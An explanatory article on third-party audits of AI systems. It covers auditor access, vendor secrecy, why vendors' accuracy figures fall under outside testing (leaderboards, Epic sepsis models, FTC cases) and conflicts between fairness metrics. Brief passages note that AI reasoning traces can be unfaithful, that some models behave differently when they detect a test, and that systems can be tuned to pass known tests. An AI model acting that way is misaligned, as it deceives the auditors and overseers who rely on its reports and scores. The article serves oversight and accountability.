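# Third-party audits of what AI systems know and how they reason

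## What does a third-party audit of an AI system examine?

An audit of an AI system is a documented check of the system, or of claims about it, against criteria the auditor sets in advance. It is a third-party audit when the auditors neither built the system nor are buying it. Companies now sell AI for work in which mistakes can have serious consequences, including drug advice, legal research and the screening of job applicants, and buyers mostly have to rely on what the vendor (the company that develops or sells the system) reports about its own product. Academics and journalists test public products without asking permission, but they see only what any customer sees. The Federation of American Scientists therefore overstates slightly when it writes, in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026), that safety claims about AI rest entirely on evaluations that companies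 produce or on assessors whom companies select.

Outsiders usually want to know what a system learned from, which documents it draws on when it answers, and how it gets from the question to the answer, none of which they can determine from the answer alone.

### One question in a hospital

Suppose a hospital licenses an assistant that answers staff questions about medicines. A junior doctor asks it whether it is all right to prescribe clarithromycin, an antibiotic, for a chest infection in a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner. The assistant replies that the combination is fine. However, clarithromycin can strengthen the effect of warfarin and lead to bleeding, so a good answer would suggest another antibiotic or more frequent clotting tests.

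The mistake could have entered at several points. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes deployed products as pipelines in which one or more models work alongside data sources and other software, and notes that a failure can start in the data collection or in the connections between the parts.

The central part of the system is a language model, a program that generates text using billions of numbers called parameters. A company set those numbers by training the model on an enormous collection of text and other data, called its training content. If that content included little about this pair of drugs, or included prescribing advice that doctors have since dropped, the model may have learned the wrong thing. Nobody can find the sentence responsible by looking through the parameters. The company that trained the model at least has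 the training content, but the doctor and the hospital don't, and neither does the vendor if it rents its model from a larger firm.

Before the doctor's question reaches the model, the vendor's software adds standing instructions, called the system prompt, which users normally never see. An instruction to keep answers under forty words is harmless in a sales demonstration, but it could lead the model to leave out the warning about bleeding. The vendor can read these instructions and rewrite them overnight, but the hospital sees them only if its contract provides for that.

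Many products of this sort also use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software searches a stored collection of documents, the knowledge base, and passes the best-matching passages to the model, which writes its answer from them. *Development of retrieval-augmented generation–based large language model for drug-induced liver injury* (Rao, Cholankeril and colleagues, 2026) describes a real system of this kind. It divides 1,343 reference entries on drugs into 8,759 indexed segments, and its search gives priority to the drug in question and weights the sections of an entry differently. In the invented hospital, the search might return the clarithromycin entry on dosing and miss the one on interactions, or the knowledge base might still contain a guideline that the hospital withdrew last year. The model may also answer from its training even when it receives a good passage. The vendor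 can inspect the whole index and the passages behind each answer, whereas the hospital knows only which documents it supplied, and the doctor sees only the citations displayed on the screen.

Many recent models write out working text before answering, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought. In this example, the model might write that the guideline lists no interaction and the prescription can go ahead. The trace would be very useful to an auditor, but it can be unfaithful, meaning that it leaves out or misstates what determined the answer. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) warned that the justifications language models give for their decisions tend not to match their actual reasoning. Whoever runs the model has the raw trace, but customers may get only a rewritten summary or nothing.

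The draft then goes through an output filter, separate software that blocks or edits it. The model may have written a warning that a clumsy rule against dosing advice deleted. The reverse case is more awkward for an auditor, because a model can regularly draft dangerous answers while the filter catches them, and the product looks safe until somebody adjusts the filter. A doctor using the product can't tell a sound model from a bad model behind a good filter. Only people with access to the vendor's systems can compare the draft with the final answer.

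The log is the record that remains afterwards. A useful one holds the question, the passages, the versions of the model and of the instructions, and the answer as the doctor saw it. If the vendor keeps only the answer, or deletes everything after thirty days, nobody can work out in March why the assistant gave bad advice in January. The log also contains patients' details, so an outsider needs an agreement with the vendor or the hospital to read it.

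### Who does the checking

Auditors in other fields classify audits by who conducts them. Under ISO's international standard *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), an organisation conducts a first-party audit of itself, a customer or other interested party conducts a second-party audit, and an independent body, such as a certifier or regulator, conducts a third-party audit. *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, makes much the same distinction for AI between checks by firms that develop it, firms that deploy it and outside providers.

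The vendor of the hospital assistant can run thousands of test questions and examine every part it built, but it also has a launch date to meet. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes pressure on companies' own safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early, and a tendency in close-knit teams to stop voicing doubts. The hospital's pharmacists have a different stake because they will have to use the product, and they know the local patients. But they test what concerns their own wards and have little reason to publish. A third party can publish its findings and compare one vendor with another. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, accepts that outside assessments can help confirm safety claims and can add independence of method and expertise.

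Auditors who are more independent of the vendor tend to have less access to the system. Vadlamani and colleagues describe a common arrangement in which in-house teams see everything, trusted outside auditors see some of the internals, and regulators sometimes see all of them. In this arrangement, academics and civil society groups, who have no obligations to the vendor, can only type in questions and read the replies.

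Sources also define "third-party" differently. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, use it only for auditors the audited company did not hire, and call hired auditors "external". The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* applies it to assessment by any organisation other than the developer or deployer, including firms the vendor pays. Under this wider definition, the label alone does not show who paid for an audit.

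### What turns a test into an audit

An auditor tests a stated claim against evidence, so trying out an AI assistant for an afternoon is not an audit. Brundage and colleagues call testing claims against evidence verification, and they distinguish it from evaluation, which covers any measurement or analysis of a system's properties. The audits they propose include both.

Suppose a brochure claims that a hospital's AI assistant is 98% accurate. Nobody can check this without knowing which questions it covers and whether a true answer that omits a risk of bleeding counts as correct. A checkable version would be that, on questions about pairs of drugs the hospital stocks, the assistant agrees with the current national drug reference at least 98% of the time, and that leaving out a serious interaction counts as an error.

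Two careful analysts can reach opposite conclusions from the same data if they use different standards. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool used in American criminal justice to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica argued that its false alarms fell more heavily on Black defendants. The developer replied that the tool met a different test of fairness, calibration, under which a given score should mean the same likelihood of reoffending regardless of race. A vendor that chooses the standard can strongly influence the result, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to set the measures and criteria themselves.

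An audit's result also depends on who has the burden of proof. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical hypothesis test, in which the starting assumption acts as a legal presumption. Suppose the auditor asks the hospital assistant 300 questions. If the true error rate is 2%, the assistant should make about six errors, and it would make twelve or more by chance only about one time in fifty. An auditor who presumes that the vendor is right would therefore reject the claim at twelve or more errors. An auditor who presumes that the error rate is 2% or worse until the vendor shows otherwise would, at the same strictness, accept the claim only if the assistant made no more than one error. If it made between two and eleven errors, the result would depend on which presumption the auditor started with.

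That calculation is invalid if the vendor chose the questions. Casper and colleagues point out that developers who know the tests can adjust the system's output on those cases and leave the underlying flaw in place. The standard example is Volkswagen's diesel cars, which ran cleaner when their software detected an emissions test. The choice of when to test can also bias the results. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes how, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. The vendor of the hospital assistant could also replace the audited model the week after the auditor leaves.

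Finally, the auditor has to be free to report the findings. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, 2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets out terms that include full editorial control for the evaluator, no payment that depends on the findings, and protection from retaliation. Under these terms, companies could redact only for a limited time, and only to protect interests such as privacy, security and intellectual property. Such terms are harder to enforce than to write, and *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds gaps in AEF-1, the forum's standard for independent evaluations. The standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and it cannot stop an evaluator from softening a verdict in the hope of being invited back.

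### Four kinds of access

The hope of being invited back influences auditors because the vendor usually decides what they may see. Casper and colleagues sort this access into four kinds.

With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. In the hospital, an auditor could word the warfarin question two hundred ways and discover that the warning disappears whenever the doctor uses a brand name. That would be solid evidence of a fault, which the vendor could not easily dispute, but it would not show the cause. Finding no other faults in the two hundred questions would also not prove that there are none.

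Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probability that the model assigned to each possible next word. The auditor might find that the model gave "fine" a probability of 51% and "dangerous" 49%, even though the sentence the doctor read sounded confident.

White-box access lets an auditor inspect the model's parameters and its activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, and retrain the model experimentally. An auditor could train a small classifier on the activations to see whether they carry information about the interaction even when the assistant says there is no problem. If they do, the problem may lie in how the system uses what it has learned, and more training text about warfarin may be the wrong remedy. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are still imperfect.

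Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model: training data, code, documents, logs, internal test findings, and conversations with staff. With this access, the auditor could check the history of the knowledge base, find that the withdrawn guideline stayed in the index for five months, and use the log to count how many doctors received advice drawn from it.

These are not successive levels of access, each including the last, because an auditor with every parameter of the model would still know nothing about the old guideline, which was never in the model. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from NTIA, the American government's telecommunications and information agency, sensibly argues that the access an auditor needs depends on the question. Inputs and outputs may be enough to show that a system discriminates unlawfully. How far they suffice for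 harder questions is disputed. Cen and Alur treat such black-box access as the minimum for a meaningful audit, while Casper and colleagues consider it too little for a rigorous one.

### Why vendors hold back

Vendors have real reasons to limit what outsiders see, and the reasons differ with the material.

The first concern about an audit is that it could expose trade secrets. A small company selling a hospital assistant may have added little more than instructions and a search method to a rented model, and a competitor who saw both could copy them quickly. Larger developers also worry about leaks that are harder to spot. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators can infer a model's size and architecture from word probabilities, and that people who assess several companies may unintentionally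 carry know-how from one to the next.

Personal data raises a different difficulty, because the vendor cannot accept the privacy risk on behalf of the people the data describes. Patients did not agree to let an auditor read about their warfarin. The problem also arises outside hospitals; in NTIA's example, checking for discrimination in lending might require loan applicants' records.

Copyright is the reason for withholding training data that vendors are least likely to advertise. The data may include books, articles and images that the developer had no licence to use, and opening the collection may give evidence to people who could sue. Some commenters to NTIA wanted creators to have a right to request access to datasets to look for such evidence. Casper and colleagues thought that auditors might need the training data to judge whether a developer had complied with copyright law. When they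 wrote, lawyers were still arguing over whether such training counts as fair use. Even a vendor that believes it acted lawfully could keep the collection closed on legal advice. That is rational for the company, but it gives the public less reason to accept the secrecy than protecting a patient's privacy does.

Another risk is theft. A model's parameters are a file, and whoever copies it gets the result of an expensive training run and can use the model without the vendor's filters. A model can also be misused without being copied. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators sometimes work with a version that does not refuse harmful requests, which a malicious evaluator could use for a cyberattack, and that knowing a filter's weak points would help anyone who wanted to get past it. They regard leaks by evaluators as unlikely and think that safeguards familiar from other industries,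 such as temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and confidentiality agreements, would probably contain the risks. Those safeguards take staff time.

None of this justifies refusing all access. Vendors have a strong case for keeping a model's parameters secret, but it is hard to justify hiding from a hospital which edition of its own guideline the assistant searched. Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether a vendor is protecting a secret or its sales. Casper and colleagues cite Google's 2021 lobbying of the European Union, in which the company claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code. They call this claim unsubstantiated. Some developers have since begun to allow outside access. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026, although Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*,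 judges that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

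## Why do vendors' accuracy figures often fall when outsiders test the system?

Outsiders who repeat a vendor's measurement of its own product often get a worse result. This can happen even if the vendor didn't lie, because it may have published the best of several scores, tested the product on people quite unlike those the customer will use it on, or never settled what counts as an error. A buyer can spot some of these problems without special access if the vendor explains how it got the figure.

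### The best of many tries

Every test score is partly luck. Suppose the vendor of the hospital assistant builds 27 versions, each right 90% of the time in the long run, and tests each on its own random set of 300 questions. The scores will scatter around 90% with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of about 1.7 percentage points. If the vendor publishes only the top score, that score will probably be near 93.5%, about 3.5 points above the version's long-run accuracy.

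This bonus grows with the number of versions tested, but most of it comes from the first few. If scores follow a bell curve, a single score has a 97.7% chance of landing less than two standard deviations above the average. The chance that all 27 do so is 0.977²⁷, or about 54%, which leaves a 46% chance that the best score lands higher. The best score is expected to exceed the average by 0.56 standard deviations with two tries, 1.54 with ten, 2.0 with 27 and 2.25 with fifty. A longer test shrinks the bonus, since four times as many questions halve the standard deviation. The bonus is also smaller if all the versions answer the same questions, because their scores then tend to rise and fall together. If the vendor runs the winning version once more on new questions, its expected score is 90% again.

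Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, looked for this effect on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The site uses the votes to rate each model, and AI companies advertise their rankings. The researchers examined records of about two million of these contests and found that some companies were privately testing several unreleased versions and could choose which one to publish. Meta tested 27 in March 2025 alone, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models.

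The researchers also submitted one of their own models twice under different names, without disclosing that the two were identical. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069. On this scale, a 17-point gap means voters would prefer the higher-rated model only about 52% of the time, but the ranking was so crowded that four other models ranked between the two copies.

LMArena, the company that runs the site, disputes much of this. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the margins of error of the two scores overlap, so the difference is ordinary statistical noise. That is true, but a company can gain from noise alone by picking its best score. LMArena's argument about the size of the gain is better. Singh and colleagues estimated the gain with a simulation whose spread they chose themselves, and they report the result inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten versions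 in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes come in.

The disagreement is about the standard deviation. A gain of 50 points from twenty tries implies a standard deviation of about 27 points, while a gain of 11 from fifty tries implies about five. The margins on the duplicated model were roughly 20 points either way, which suggests a standard deviation of about ten if they are the usual 95% margins. If so, the best of 27 identical copies would have scored about 20 points too high at that stage of voting. That is much less than the simulation suggested, but still enough to overtake several competitors.

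LMArena also argues that a good test should help companies find their best model. This is reasonable when the versions really differ, because the winner may then mostly deserve its high score. But such a test helps customers only if they get the winner, and Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one the company released to the public. They acknowledge that several of them work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product.

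LMArena has since promised that if a company tested more than ten versions at once, it will mark the resulting score as provisional until it has 2,000 fresh votes. No similar safeguard applies to the score in a brochure, so a vendor can try 27 sets of instructions on its own fixed test, print the best result, and keep printing it for years.

### Questions the model has already seen

Many standard tests are on the web, often with the answers, so they can end up in a model's training data. A model that has memorised an answer gets the mark even if it couldn't have worked the problem out. Suppose a model can solve 60% of new questions of some type, but a fifth of the test was in its training data and it gets all of those right. It will score 68%. An outsider who writes new questions will find 60%, and the vendor may be puzzled by the difference, because a test can get into the training data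 by accident.

Training on questions that resemble a test can also raise a model's score. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on the same amount of data, but increased the share taken from Chatbot Arena from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of questions similar to those on the site, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Companies that host their own models are well placed to train this way because they receive every question the site's visitors ask those models.

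LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and that a language model grades the answers, so the experiment does not show that human voters would have been equally impressed. That is a fair objection about the leaderboard, but many vendors' tests are more like ArenaHard than like a public vote, because they also use a fixed set of questions and an automatic grader.

The same thing can happen without a leak. Suppose the hospital assistant's developers keep 300 private test questions, study the failures every week and adjust the system's instructions until the failures go away. After a few months, the assistant will be very good at those 300 questions, but not necessarily at others. Developers have to fix faults, but they can also keep a second set of questions that nobody looks at until the product is finished, and use it only once.

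### Different settings

OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. In 2025, Epoch AI, the research group that runs the test, got about 10% when it tried the released model. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have given the model more computing time per problem, used better supporting software, or used a different selection of the problems. Later models score far higher on FrontierMath, but differences like these can still produce such gaps.

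If so, both scores could be correct, each for its own setup. A company that wants to measure the best its model can do has good reason to let it run for an hour and take a vote among many attempts, but customers usually get a cheaper setting that answers in seconds. The hospital assistant could lose accuracy in the same way if the vendor tested it with twenty retrieved passages per question but sold it with five to save money. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test, which makes it even harder to judge how closely the test matches real use.

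An outsider can't tell from the score alone why a vendor's accuracy figure fell. Brundage and colleagues observe that companies rarely publish the exact conditions of a test, or enough detail to judge whether its results apply to other situations. Readers also usually can't tell whether a company softened or withheld bad results.

### Different patients

Medicine has the best evidence on what happens when a product moves from the vendor's test sites to other hospitals. Epic Systems, an American company whose software holds more than 325 million patients' records, sells models that make predictions from those records. One warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early.

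The usual measure of such a model is the AUROC, the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who develops the condition than to one who doesn't. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for the first version of its sepsis model, based on studies at three sites. Wong and colleagues tested it on 38,455 admissions at the University of Michigan in 2021 and got 0.63.

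The drop looks worse when counted in patients. About 66 of every 1,000 people admitted in Michigan had sepsis. At the alert setting Wong's team examined, the model would have flagged about 180 of the 1,000, including 22 with sepsis, and missed the other 44 people who had it.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) covers 22 outside studies of this and other Epic models, with more than 2.3 million patients. The table shows Epic's figures beside the pooled outside results.

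| What the Epic model predicts | Epic's AUROC | Outside AUROC, pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Death (end-of-life care index) | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The accuracy of the deterioration model, which predicts death or an unplanned move to intensive care, almost matched the vendor's figure. The other models were less accurate than their vendors reported, some slightly and some by a lot. The sepsis figure is an average, and results varied widely between hospitals. At the nine sites in a 2023 study by Lyons, the AUROC ranged from 0.54, hardly better than guessing, to 0.72.

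One reason is that Epic trained its models on data from a few hospitals, whose patients and routines may be unusual. Its first sepsis model also used antibiotics as a predictor, which Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) mention as another likely cause in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so a model that relies on those orders can look accurate in a retrospective test while giving the doctor little new information. It may also do badly in a hospital where doctors prescribe antibiotics earlier or later.

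Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using data on its own past patients. Epic staff told Wong's team in a video call that its AUROC was between 0.83 and 0.86 at three sites. The team then tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems and found values from 0.82 to 0.92. The vendor's figures held up this time, and two of the four systems scored above the vendor's range. The new version also beat the old one at every site, but more than 100 organisations were still using the old one in August 2025, according to Epic.

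The favourable range depends on how one counts. The model produces a new score every fifteen minutes. Wong and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 by judging each hospital visit as a whole, counting the model as right about a patient with sepsis if any score before the onset crossed the alert line. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* describes judging by the patient as a common approach. When Wong's team judged every score separately, by whether sepsis followed within four hours, the AUROC fell to between 0.75 and 0.86, and over the whole stay to between 0.72 and 0.83. A vendor could truthfully publish any of these ranges. A nurse would have had to check between 24 and 69 high scores to find one patient who developed sepsis in the next four hours.

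The test also left out some patients. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, because it found those scores unstable in its own tests. The researchers followed this advice, which removed 9.8% to 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. Michigan lost the most. At the setting where the model caught 60% of the remaining Michigan cases, it caught only about 42% of all sepsis cases there. Excluding those patients may be medically sensible, since someone who arrives with obvious sepsis needs treatment more than a prediction. But a hospital that expects to catch 60% of its sepsis cases should know about the exclusion.

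### The wrong kind of text

Sometimes the vendor hasn't tested the product on its intended use. Workado, an Arizona company, advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98.3% accurate. Its customers were mainly marketers, students and other writers. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against misleading advertising, and its 2025 complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, traced the figure to its source.

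Students in Norway built the model behind Workado's detector for an undergraduate thesis on spotting machine-written academic text. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and put it online with their test results. Workado advertised the model's score on academic text. According to the FTC, the company never tested the tool on marketing copy or on text from the other chatbots named in its advertisements.

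The students had tested their model on non-academic text, where its best accuracy was 74.5% and it recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written passages. In its press announcement, the FTC mistakenly calls 53% the tool's accuracy and compares it to a coin toss. According to the complaint, 53% is the share of AI-written text that the model caught. If both results came from one test with equal amounts of human and AI writing, the model must have correctly cleared about 96% of the human writing, whereas a coin toss would have cleared only half. Such a tool would miss a great deal of AI text but would rarely lead to a false accusation against a student.

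Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the FTC made its order final in August 2025. The company must have evidence that is sufficient in quantity, quality and timeliness for any future claim about how well its detectors work. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), it must also describe that evidence on the product's web page within a day of making the claim.

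The students had published everything that contradicted the advertisement, so the case required no privileged access to the model. A customer could have found the same material within an hour if Workado had said whose model it was using.

### Errors too rare to count

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' records. Hallucinations are statements that a model makes up, and Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general investigated and, in announcing a settlement in September 2024, said the company's figures were "likely inaccurate". Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces denied any wrongdoing, said the announcement misrepresented the settlement, and paid no penalty. The settlement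 did not establish the true rate.

The claim's meaning is unclear, because one in 100,000 summaries is a very different rate from one in 100,000 sentences. If a summary has fifty sentences, the second reading allows a severe error in one summary in 2,000. The rate also depends on which errors count as severe. Fox's *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company* mentions a test in which two older models summarised 50 medical notes. OpenAI's GPT-4o produced 21 summaries with incorrect information, and all 50 of its summaries contained overly general statements. Its error rate was 42% or 100%, depending on whether vagueness counts as an error. Sellers of legal research tools face the same question when they advertise low hallucination rates.

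Suppose that Pieces had defined everything perfectly. It would still have needed a remarkable amount of checking. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* randomly chosen cases is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. To be 95% confident that the rate is below some limit, one wants this chance to be no more than 5% at that limit:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, the limit is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A hospital that checks 300 answers and finds no errors can conclude only that the error rate is probably below 1%. To support a severe-error rate below one in 100,000, someone has to check about 300,000 summaries and find none. If one turns up, the number needed rises to about 474,000.

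Pieces had enough summaries to check, having announced that it had generated more than 5.4 million, but checking them takes a lot of labour. At five minutes each, 300,000 checks take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work for one person. A vendor can use another AI model as the checker, but then the estimate has to account for that model's mistakes. If the model detects only half of the severe errors, 300,000 checks that find none support an upper limit of two severe errors per 100,000 summaries instead of one. To measure how many it detects, people have to test it on many summaries with known severe errors, which are rare by the vendor's own account.

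So a rate like this deserves suspicion before anyone examines the product. It may be true, but very few vendors could know that. According to Fox, the settlement requires Pieces, for five years, to explain what such a figure means and how the company calculated it, or to hire an independent auditor to substantiate its products' performance.

### Why vendors should still test their own products

At a 2024 workshop, Rumman Chowdhury, head of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, complained that AI companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves" (Stanford HAI, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, 2024). The complaint is accurate, but outsiders could not do all of the testing themselves. The vendor knows which parts of its product are fragile and can test a change the same afternoon. Epic's warning about first-hour scores came from its own testing,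 and an outsider unaware of the warning might have blamed the model for scores that Epic tells hospitals to ignore. When errors are rare, the vendor may also be the only party with enough cases to count them.

Some developers publish results that make them look worse. The Norwegian students voluntarily reported how badly their detector did outside academic writing, and the FTC based its case on those results. They also released the model, so anyone who doubted the results could run it themselves. An accuracy figure published with the model, the questions and the grading method is much stronger evidence than a bare percentage, even if whoever calculated it wanted it to be high. Published questions can't reliably test later models, which may have trained on them, so a careful vendor releases some and keeps the rest private.

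Outside tests have flaws too. In the table, the AUROC for Epic's end-of-life index drops from 0.89 to 0.76, but the lower figure comes from Patel and colleagues, who pooled three studies, two of which included only cancer patients. Predicting who will die within a group of very sick people is much harder than telling the very sick from the fairly healthy, so a model's AUROC can fall even if the model is just as good as before. The third study covered 215,731 people aged 65 or over and found an AUROC of 0.82, which is still below Epic's figure but halves the gap. The pooling method also gives small studies considerable weight when results differ widely between sites, so a study of 871 cancer patients can lower the average considerably.

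An unusual mix of patients can also raise a model's score. The vendor's figure for Epic's second sepsis model may have held up partly because the outside test was easier. The test included everyone who came through the emergency department. At the two health systems with the highest scores, half of all visits lasted about five hours or less, and people who go home the same day are mostly easy to tell from people with sepsis. The old model did better in this test too, reaching 0.84 at one site.

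Outsiders can also make the leaderboard mistake in reverse. A researcher who tests 27 equally good products and writes about the worst will, on average, report a score two standard deviations too low. Journals and newspapers are probably more interested in a product that fails than in one that works as advertised. An outside result therefore needs the same checks as a vendor's: how many things the testers tried, on whom, and with which settings.

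### What to look for beside a figure

A usable version of the claim that the hospital assistant is 98% accurate might read: "We tested version 3.2, with the settings we sell, on 1,000 questions drawn at random from those staff asked at four hospitals that had no part in developing it. Two pharmacists graded each answer against the current national drug reference and counted a missing serious interaction as an error. They found 20 errors, which puts the error rate between 1.2% and 3.1% with 95% confidence. We chose this version before we looked at these questions, and we excluded no answers."

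A vendor that had done the work could write that in an afternoon without revealing trade secrets. Each part rules out a problem from the cases above. Vendors are least likely to volunteer the sentence about choosing the version first, and outsiders find it hardest to check, because only the vendor knows how many other versions it tried. A buyer can at least ask for it in writing, since a false answer would then be a false statement to a customer. Figures on bias need the same details, plus the number of people in each group.

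Even with all of this attached, the figure describes performance at four other hospitals. Patel and colleagues and Wong and colleagues both urge hospitals to test these models on their own patients before relying on them. Results for the same sepsis model ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine sites, which is a strong reason to do so. For the assistant, a pharmacist could grade its answers to 300 real questions from the hospital's own wards in about a week. That is far too few to confirm a claim of one error in 100,000, but enough to show whether a product advertised as 98% accurate is wrong one time in ten.

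## What does a vendor's own bias figure show?

IntelliVision, a Californian company whose facial recognition software is used in home security systems, advertised that the software had zero gender or racial bias. In December 2024 the FTC alleged that the company had no evidence for this and had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people and computer-made variants, although it advertised training on millions of faces. Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* adds that test results from NIST, the American government's standards agency, undercut the claims. The company settled, and the FTC's final order lets it advertise a lack of bias only if competent and reliable testing supports the claim.

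No test could have supported a claim of zero bias. If a vendor tests its software on 1,000 women and 1,000 men and finds ten errors in each group, sampling error means the true error rates could still differ by almost a percentage point, nearly as much as the measured error rate of 1%. The vendor also has to decide which errors to count. A door camera can lock out a resident or let in a stranger, and it may make one of these errors equally often for men and women but not the other.

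### One tool, three verdicts

Suppose a vendor sells software that flags job applicants as likely to quit within a year. To test it, an employer hires 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, regardless of the flags, and tracks who quits within a year.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Left within a year | 500 | 200 |
| Stayed | 500 | 800 |
| Flagged, and left | 300 | 120 |
| Flagged, but stayed | 100 | 40 |

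Under demographic parity, the tool should flag the same share of each group. The tool fails this test because it flags 40% of group A and 16% of group B. Under equal false-positive rates, it should wrongly flag the same share of the people who stayed in each group. It fails this test too, with 20% in group A and 5% in group B. Predictive parity requires flags to be right equally often in both groups, and the tool passes, since 75% of its flags are right in each. The vendor could truthfully advertise that its flags are equally reliable for both groups, even though an applicant from group A who would stay is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as one from group B.

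Better engineering won't remove the conflict unless it makes the flags perfect. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation that connects these quantities:

FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false-positive rate, and *p* is the base rate, the share of the group who leave. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are right. FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of leavers the tool misses.

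The equation follows from counting. Out of *N* people, *pN* leave, and the tool correctly flags *pN* × (1 − FNR) of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, or ⅓ in this example. Multiplying the number of correct flags by this ratio gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing that by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who stay gives the false-positive rate. The rate is 1 × ⅓ × 0.6, or 20%, for group A and ¼ × ⅓ × 0.6, or 5%, for group B.

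Only the first factor differs between the groups, so the whole gap comes from their base rates. The vendor could lower group A's false-positive rate to 5% and keep 75% of that group's flags correct, but the tool would then catch only 75 of the group's 500 leavers instead of 300. Or it could give both groups a 5% false-positive rate and a 40% false-negative rate. Flags would then be correct 92% of the time in group A and 75% in group B.

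### The COMPAS dispute

The argument over COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending, was a conflict of this kind. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) describes how ProPublica's reporters took the scores of more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked who reoffended within two years. COMPAS had rated 45% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend above low risk, compared with 23% of the white defendants. Among defendants who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants low-risk.

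Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that defendants the tool rated high-risk reoffended at about the same rate regardless of race, a property called predictive parity. Northpointe's and ProPublica's figures were both correct. Chouldechova found that 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants in ProPublica's data reoffended. Those base rates and ProPublica's error rates imply that the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of defendants rated high-risk who reoffended, was about 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. To cut the false-positive rate for Black defendants to 23% at the same PPV, COMPAS would have had to miss about 62% of Black reoffenders instead of 28%.

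The base rates are also open to dispute. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in how ProPublica assembled its data had inflated the overall share of reoffenders from 36.2% to 45.1%. The correction barely changes the error rates ProPublica relied on, but it changes the predictive values Northpointe relied on. The conflict remains as long as the corrected base rates still differ by race. Both the 45.1% and 36.2% figures leave out people who reoffended without getting caught.

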